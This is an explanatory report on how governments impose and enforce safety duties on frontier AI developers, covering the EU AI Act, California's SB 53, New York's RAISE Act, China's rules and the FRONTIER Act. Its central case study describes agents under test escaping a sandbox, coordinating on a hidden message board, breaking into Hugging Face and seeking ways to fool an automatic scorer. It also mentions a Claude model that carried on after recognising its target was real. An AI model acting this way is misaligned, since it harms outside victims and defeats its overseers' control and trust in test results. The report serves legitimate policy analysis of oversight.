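# How governments make AI developers follow safety requirements, and how well it works

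## What it means for a government to direct an AI developer

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. For years governments left the safety of those models largely to the companies. Governments have now begun to impose binding safety rules on AI developers and to enforce them with demands for information, fines, lawsuits and orders to withdraw a model. They have long directed companies this way in aviation, banking and medicine, but the practice is new in AI, where officials must direct work that few people outside the companies can follow, on products whose behavior even their makers cannot fully predict.

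A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, though each law sets its own threshold. A *requirement* is a standing legal duty on every developer in a class, such as assessing each new model for certain dangers or reporting serious incidents within a set number of days. An *order* legally obliges one named developer to do or stop doing something, usually because something has already gone wrong. *Compliance* means doing what a requirement or order demands. *Enforcement* means government action to detect breaches, prove them, and impose consequences or corrections. A cautious developer may comply with a law that nobody enforces, and a developer that has paid a large fine may still continue the conduct it was fined for.

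A commitment is binding, rather than voluntary, if a developer faces legal consequences for breaking it. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. A company that breaks it may damage its reputation, but no court will enforce it. A developer's *safety framework*, its written plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, is also voluntary at first, since the company wrote it and may rewrite it. A legislature can change that by requiring developers to publish a framework and follow it, which makes it illegal for a company to break its own plan.

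### Standards, visibility and compliance

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made an early and detailed case for binding rules. It was written by people at universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gives three reasons why the most capable models need their own rules. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, so a developer may not know what it has built. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly, which lets users get around the first developer's safeguards.

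"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three measures. Standard-setting bodies would work out what developers must do. Registration and reporting duties, along with protection for whistleblowers, would let regulators see what goes on inside the companies. Either a supervisory authority with power to find and punish breaches, or a system of licences for releasing and perhaps developing frontier models, would secure compliance. The paper called self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough. It said that, at a minimum, developers should assess risks thoroughly, let outside experts examine their models, follow set protocols that tie release to the assessed risk, and keep monitoring models after release.

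The proposal defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a statute. It expressed equal concern about stifling useful work and about moving too slowly. Its recommendation that oversight begin while a company is still developing a model, rather than at release, has held up particularly well.

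### From an aim to a developer's conduct

Suppose a government wants to ensure that no AI model breaks into a stranger's computers during testing. Six steps separate that aim from what engineers do.

1. Legal authority. Some public body needs the power to direct the developer. Power over products on sale does not reach a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.
2. A stated requirement. The law has to set out what the developer must do, in terms that somebody can check. "Test responsibly" gives an engineer nothing to do and a court nothing to measure.
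3. Information. Officials have to learn what the developer did, and soon enough for it to matter.
4. Expert judgement. Someone must see what the information means, and tell a harmless fault in a log from the beginning of a break-out.
5. A consequence. A breach has to cost the developer something or force a change. A fine may do it, or a court order to alter the company's practices, which California has gone to court to seek.
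6. Execution. People inside the company have to find the model, halt the test, change the settings and keep them changed.

Strength at one step does not make up for failure at another. A large fine won't deter a developer that expects never to be caught, and complete records are no use to an office where nobody can understand them. If each of the six steps worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all six would work together only about 53 per cent of the time (0.9^6). This figure is only an illustration, since real failures are seldom independent. An office short of experts, for example, will also write vaguer requirements and ask for the wrong documents.

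Governments seem to have found the early steps easier than the later ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, rated the readiness of 24 countries. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation, verification, compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings were based on public information, so they miss any testing capacity that a government does not disclose and tend to give newly announced institutions too much credit.

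### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

The third step is hard because the developer knows more than the regulator about its models and its own conduct, a problem called *information asymmetry*. For example, a restaurant may be legally required to keep its chicken cold. If the refrigerator fails on Saturday and the owner fixes it on Monday, an inspector who arrives on Tuesday will find everything at four degrees. The owner has broken the rule but goes unpunished, even if the rule is clear, the inspector is competent and the penalty is stiff. The inspector could reduce this asymmetry by requiring the owner to install a thermometer that keeps a record. Reporting duties for AI developers are meant to work in roughly the same way.

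The *expertise gap* is a separate difficulty in which the regulator lacks the people, tools or access to models it needs to judge what the developer tells it. For example, the record would still be useless to an inspector who could not read a thermometer.

Unlike the restaurant owner, who knew that the refrigerator had failed, the people in charge of a large AI developer may not understand a failure even when the company has all the evidence of it. This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

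### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to autonomous AI agents, which are AI models given tools and left to carry out long tasks by themselves. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

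OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. The next day staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had left behind, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face the same day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) told the public that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

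The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and relied on a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents could install software through an internal service, and they used flaws in that service to get out. They reached the public internet on 8 July and found login credentials that other people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, and copied four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part.

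Two reports on the attack appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical account of the incident and of its own response. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was by two researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It estimated that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had set up to work in isolation, had found a way to write to one another on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

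The two reports disagree about why the agents went to Hugging Face. OpenAI's account is that they were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and their explanation is more convincing. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they hardly needed to steal answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check *how* they had obtained the flag, and they went to Hugging Face for clues about fooling it. OpenAI had never switched on any such check. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

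The two accounts largely agree on the conditions that triggered the agents' behaviour. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI reported that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Its review of earlier training also found that models had sometimes been rewarded for bypassing a broken or blocked task by forbidden means, which taught them to do it again.

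### The warnings

The most useful part of OpenAI's report for a regulator is the chronology before the attack. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note in the software service asking any other agent to upload the file. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought the service down, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents reached the internet again the next day.

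OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also wrote that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant. If a regulator with full legal powers had asked those leaders on 6 July whether agents under test were secretly working together, they could well have answered no, honestly but wrongly. A duty to report serious incidents would have had the same problem, because someone has to recognise an incident before reporting it. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the prototype.

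Stopping the model took time even after OpenAI wanted to stop it. The company blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and by 23 July believed it had shut down all work with that family of models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI would have had to use the same people and tools to carry out a government order.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning, and claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but no outsider has confirmed it in the published reports. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of their investigation excluded the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and agreed the dates and questions with the company. OpenAI could also remove any non-public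 information from what they wrote. They took no fee, described OpenAI's staff as forthcoming, and stood by their conclusions. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly because they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

The evidence was hard to analyze even with access. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found several errors in its work and expected that there were more. A regulator's staff would face the same volume of records, probably with less help from the company. One reader, commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong, wanted legislators to consider compelling companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently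 severe incidents, with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after an air crash.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. A misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the models connected to the internet, though their instructions said they had no connection, whereas OpenAI's models had forced their way out. One Claude model carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so a regulator that relied on complaints from victims would not have heard from them.

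## What the laws require, and which developers and activities they reach

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models for dangerous capabilities when the models broke into other organisations' computers. Several laws now require frontier developers to run such tests. The wording of each law's testing duty, and its definitions of the companies and models it covers, determine whether developers must also run the tests safely and whether the law applies to models they never intend to sell.

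### Four ways to write one duty

Governments had to decide how to word safety requirements long before AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing a result, and observes that a government can intervene at any of these stages. It can dictate the action, for example by requiring a factory to install a particular filter. It can set a target for the result, such as a limit on emissions. Or it can require the company to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and carry out the plan, which the paper calls management-based regulation. One of its main examples is food safety, where a fish processor and a slaughterhouse face different hazards and no inspector can test every package. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries whose companies differ widely and whose results are hard for a government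 to measure. Frontier AI fits the condition about measurement far better than the one about differences between companies, since a handful of companies build similar products in similar ways.

A law can also state a general principle and leave the method open. That makes four forms, and a legislature could word a single duty, to test new models for dangerous capabilities, in any of them:

| Form | Possible wording | Cost of checking | Speed of obsolescence | Room for evasion |
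|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | "Before release, run the regulator's published cyber tests ten times each and submit the logs." | Low. Officials compare the logs with the list. | Fast. New models outgrow the tests. | The developer trains its model for the listed tests and looks no further. |
| General principle | "Test every model thoroughly for capabilities that could endanger the public." | High. Officials must decide what "thoroughly" means for each model. | Slow. | The developer argues for a convenient reading. |
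| Performance target | "Testing must find nine in ten of the dangerous capabilities that a government team can find." | Very high. The government needs such a team. | Moderate. The target lasts longer than the methods of measuring it. | The developer disputes what counts as a capability. |
| Own plan | "Write, publish and follow a plan for testing your models." | Low for whether a plan exists, high for whether it is any good. | Slow, if the developer keeps the plan current. | The developer writes a vague plan, or rewrites it. |

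No statute uses this exact wording, but real laws have features of all four. Compliance with the performance target is hard to measure, although the target looks the most attractive on paper because it concerns what the public cares about and lets engineers choose how to meet it. Suppose a government team finds ten dangerous capabilities in a model, and the developer had already caught nine of them. The developer has met the target, but a sample of ten is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 56 and 99.7 per cent. Officials would need many more findings per model to tell whether a developer was careful or just lucky.

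*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with general principles. Rules make a developer's obligations clearer and cost less to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which conduct would serve its aim, but they leave developers less certain of their obligations and give officials more work. A fixed rule for AI testing could go badly wrong. For example, a regulation that specified ExploitGym, the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped, would have obliged every developer to set its own agents the same unsolved tasks.

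Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and build expertise quickly. Requirements could then become more specific as knowledge improved. This advice depends mostly on two of their stated assumptions, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that they can judge whether a company's practice is adequate better than they can write detailed rules. That is plausible, since an outsider can often see that a test is weak without being able to design a strong one. But if a legislature adopts the flexible wording without the close oversight, each developer can decide what its own duty means, and Schuett and colleagues also assumed that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.

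### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act combines a principle with a detailed code. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act has no revenue threshold. It presumes systemic risk when a company trains a model with more than 10^25 calculations, unless the company persuades the European Commission otherwise.

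Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a rough stand-in for capability. One advantage is that a developer knows the figure, at least approximately, before training begins. Ten thousand chips that each sustain a million billion calculations per second would reach 10^25 calculations in about 12 days and 10^26, the American threshold, in about 116 days.

Article 55 alone gives engineers little practical detail. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI adds it for companies that sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and, for the safety chapter, xAI. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, signatories must assess and manage risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. Their evaluators need enough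 computing power, staff, documentation and time before release, for which the Code recommends at least twenty business days. Evaluators may also need a version of the model with few or no safeguards, if this is compatible with keeping the model secure.

That last condition matters because a model that refuses requests reveals little about what it could do, which is why OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual safeguards. A serious duty to test for dangerous capabilities therefore requires developers to temporarily create the most dangerous version of the model. To address this risk, the Code separately requires signatories to set a "security goal" that names the attackers they will keep out, including at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The Code treats a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat, which is unusually far-sighted for a legal text, although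 OpenAI's agents broke into another company without taking their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Most of the Code's measures rely on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so signing it does not bind a company to precise rules. It does give the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these duties, a common list of measures to question companies about. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still satisfy Article 55 and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with the Code's line by line, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about how it complies. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

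### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on plans that developers write themselves. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the European figure. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties, protects its model weights and handles other matters listed in the law. It must then follow that framework or face a civil penalty.

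California's SB 53 and the European Code both cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, but only the Code covers manipulation. SB 53 also covers models that do what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face falls far below that threshold, so it matters under SB 53 mainly as evidence of what the same models might do elsewhere.

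The two laws differ most in who sets the standard developers must meet. On security, the European Code specifies a minimum set of attackers that a signatory must be able to resist. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its security practices and then, as Kodama and Chen told laboratory staff, binds the company to the practices it has announced. A developer with weak security complies if it describes its practices honestly and follows them. No Californian official approves the framework before it takes effect or can reject it for requiring too little.

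New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same thresholds and largely the same design. It requires a more detailed framework and much faster incident reports. Since the same few companies fall under both laws, these added requirements will be the Act's practical effect for most of them.

The revenue threshold exempts small firms and universities from the heavier duties, but it also exempts a company that has raised billions of dollars from investors and sells nothing yet. Such a company could train a model as capable as any on the market and have only the lighter duties under California's law, chiefly reporting incidents and publishing basic information about new models. Compute thresholds become less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

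### China

Unlike these laws, China's rules let the government keep a product off the market until officials are satisfied. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it opens the service to the public. In practice, officials examine the submission and test the model before the company can launch, so filing works much like applying for a licence.

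The accompanying technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), lists 31 risks. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering them, draw at least 1,000 for a test, and obtain acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. Without the 5 per cent limit, a developer could pass by building a model that refuses everything.

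These numbers make compliance easy to check and give officials leverage before the public depends on the product. But most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot might write, such as challenges to the state's authority, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A thousand questions and answers reveal very little about what an agent with tools would do if left unsupervised for a week. The measures also exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so although this regime is the strictest of these at the point of release, it does almost nothing to address a failure inside the laboratory.

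### The self-written plan in practice

The first public dispute over California's SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI launch to receive that rating, which OpenAI gave as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached the High threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. A misaligned model is one that deceives its developer or pursues aims nobody gave it.

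OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised for long periods. It said that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could hardly be sure, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for autonomous work. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

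A year before the complaint, the same group could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. Under SB 53 it could allege a possible violation of law, and it could do so as an outsider because the statute requires the company to publish its framework. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence, was interpreting it after the fact, and held most of the evidence on whether the condition applied. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so vague wording protects the company that wrote it. The substance of the dispute also mattered. Five months later, different and newer OpenAI models combined hacking ability with days of unsupervised work, a combination that even OpenAI's narrower reading covered.

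The other test came the same month, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It removed a pledge, in place since 2023, to pause the development of more capable models if the company could not make them adequately safe. Anthropic would still consider delay in some circumstances, but not where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

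That argument has some merit. It is also the standard argument for binding rules, since a requirement that stops every developer at the same point removes the disadvantage of stopping alone. SB 53 sets no such point. It allows a large developer to weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic may not have needed that permission, because in December 2025 it had published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to satisfy SB 53 and had described the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its voluntary policy. A law that punishes companies for breaking their written commitments gives them a reason to put fewer commitments in the document the law covers and to keep the ambitious ones elsewhere.

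The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address part of this problem. Like SB 53, it would require large developers to publish and follow a framework and to justify significant changes within 30 days. It would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, so companies could no longer set their own minimum.

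The bill also sets a substantive standard for the largest developers. Outside assessors would judge whether a developer has reduced the dangers enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This is a form of cost-benefit test. Suppose a model is expected to bring $200 billion of benefits and has a one per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is three per cent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. A very dangerous model could therefore pass if it were profitable enough. The assessor's answer would also rest largely on judgement, because no existing test can distinguish a one per cent risk of an unprecedented event from a three per cent risk.

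### Models that stay inside the company

It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never intends to release, such as the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, but the text suggests that it does not. The Act regulates products, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before that point.

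Two arguments support a wider reading of the Act. First, the Code calls for evaluations and security measures well before release, and the Commission's guidelines allow for requests for access to a model throughout its lifecycle. The AI Office can therefore examine the laboratory history of a model that is heading for sale, but not that of a prototype that will never be sold. Second, Article 2(8)'s exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", and OpenAI's agents were undoubtedly in the real world once they had reached the internet. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which describes a planned trial and fits an escape poorly.

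The Act's duties plausibly did apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model in the attack, even while OpenAI was testing it internally. The law may therefore cover the model with the smaller role in the attack but not the one that led it. Either way, the Commission could not have fined anyone for conduct in July, because its enforcement powers began only in August.

SB 53 fits these events better. It applies from the start of training, whether or not a product follows, and requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The proposed FRONTIER Act takes the same approach. It would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it.

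Another reason to prefer this design, besides accidents in testing, is that a developer can use a model internally to write code and run experiments months before any customer sees it. If duties begin only at release, a company with a powerful but worrying model can avoid them by keeping the model in-house, where its staff have the broadest access and the public has the least information. The objection is that research needs room to fail, and that a duty attached to every experimental model would require a laboratory to write too many reports. As a compromise, California requires periodic summaries and leaves individual experiments alone.

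### State laws and federal preemption

Congress can override California's and New York's laws by passing a valid statute that conflicts with them, or by barring states from regulating the subject at all. Both are called *preemption*. Congress has not yet used this power against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

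President Donald Trump then tried to override state AI laws without a statute. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law already displaces some state AI rules by implication. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law this way (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). No court had settled the question by late November. Colorado rewrote its AI law before a judge could rule on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

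Political pressure can stop a state bill even without legal authority. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, cleared a state House committee unanimously. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died there.

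The main attempt in Congress began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing floor of state rules into a federal ceiling, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Within two weeks, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, had written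 to Congress to oppose the freeze, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in late July, contains the safety duties and a narrower preemption clause. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people that use AI, their protections for children and their control over what they buy. The narrower clause won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the broader version, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation was still not satisfied with it,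 and in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* the group also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations. Unlike the June freeze, the July bill's preemption clause has no expiry date.

Its wording leaves two large questions open. First, Section 9 does not define "new," which could mean obligations that a state enacts after the federal law or any obligation beyond the federal ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as the clause's targets, so the sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws too, but a court would start from the statute itself. Second, the list of subjects closed to states covers disclosing, auditing and reporting but does not mention banning the release of a dangerous model. Read literally, the bill might let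 a state ban a model even though the state could not require documents about it. A judge might well reject that reading, and developers would challenge it in court.

The bill also differs from California's law in which companies it covers. Its compute threshold is the same 10^26, and the count includes the original training run, later training and substantial modifications. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, which must also retain the outside assessors, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Counting spending brings in many of the well-funded companies with small sales that California's revenue test misses, although a company with no revenue would still escape the heavier duties. The Under Secretary must consider gains in algorithmic efficiency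 when reviewing the thresholds but, surprisingly, may only raise them. Those gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let companies build dangerous models with less computing power.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, and on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws that protect the public less than it does and leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not published the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revised bill would also require disclosures and audits for AI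 systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

Technology companies want a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, their trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from an assumed faster adoption of AI, so it reflects the association's assumptions more than the cost of complying with state law. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the problem that the FRONTIER Act addresses, because few of those laws concern frontier models. The ones that do are very similar, even in their compute threshold, and the Act would leave most of the others in place. The case for uniformity would be stronger if several more states adopted frontier laws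 with different definitions, tests and deadlines.

At a 1 December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia opposed broad preemption but accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give companies one standard and little reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws.

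A federal floor is hard to apply because someone has to decide which law protects more. Suppose a state law requires incident reports within 72 hours but sets weaker requirements for safety frameworks than the federal minimum. If a court compares the laws as wholes, the judge has to weigh faster reporting against a weaker framework. If it compares them provision by provision, the developer must follow the state's reporting deadline and the federal framework requirements, and so no longer has a single set of rules. Trahan's revision will have to specify one of these methods or leave the choice to judges. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes in the last weeks of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, after New York's law has taken effect.

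## How regulators find out what developers are doing

Regulators cannot enforce safety rules until they learn what a developer has done. Most of what they learn comes from the developer itself, through its published documents, incident reports and answers to official questions. Employees, victims, security researchers and journalists supply the rest. The European Commission drew on several of these sources between July and December 2026, in its first attempt to enforce the AI Act against frontier developers.

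### What developers publish

Regulators can easily obtain published documents, and outsiders can help check them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The developer chooses how much detail to include and may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the removals as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

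SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. In early July 2026, OpenAI's incident-response leaders still did not know about the agents' message board, so they could have published a reassuring account of the company's test controls without breaking that rule.

The AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that many had published no summary or one with little detail. Officials can see when a summary is missing, but a company can leave an alarming test result out of a safety report that still looks complete.

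*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, including those about computing power. Developers calculate that figure themselves, and it largely determines whether Article 55 applies to a model.

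### Incident reports and their deadlines

Officials should learn from incident reports about failures that published documents leave out. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office must give the incident's date, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model.

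The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

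The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the last category could have covered it. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board and tried to fool the scorer. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but that exclusion probably would not have applied, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company has an incentive to decide that it did not. Outsiders cannot check, because California keeps these reports out of its public records. From 2027 the Office will publish a yearly summary without names.

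The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They must report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The table applies each rule to the Hugging Face attack, assuming that the attack qualified under all of them and that OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, when its staff found the stolen credentials.

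| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | 25 July |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August |
| AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed date |

All of these dates fall after the attack ended. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alarm to the message board, a report would have been due in California on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and in New York on 30 June, well before it. But no deadline would have helped while the staff did not think a serious incident had occurred, and legislators have spent more effort on the number of days than on defining discovery.

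### Incidents that nobody reported

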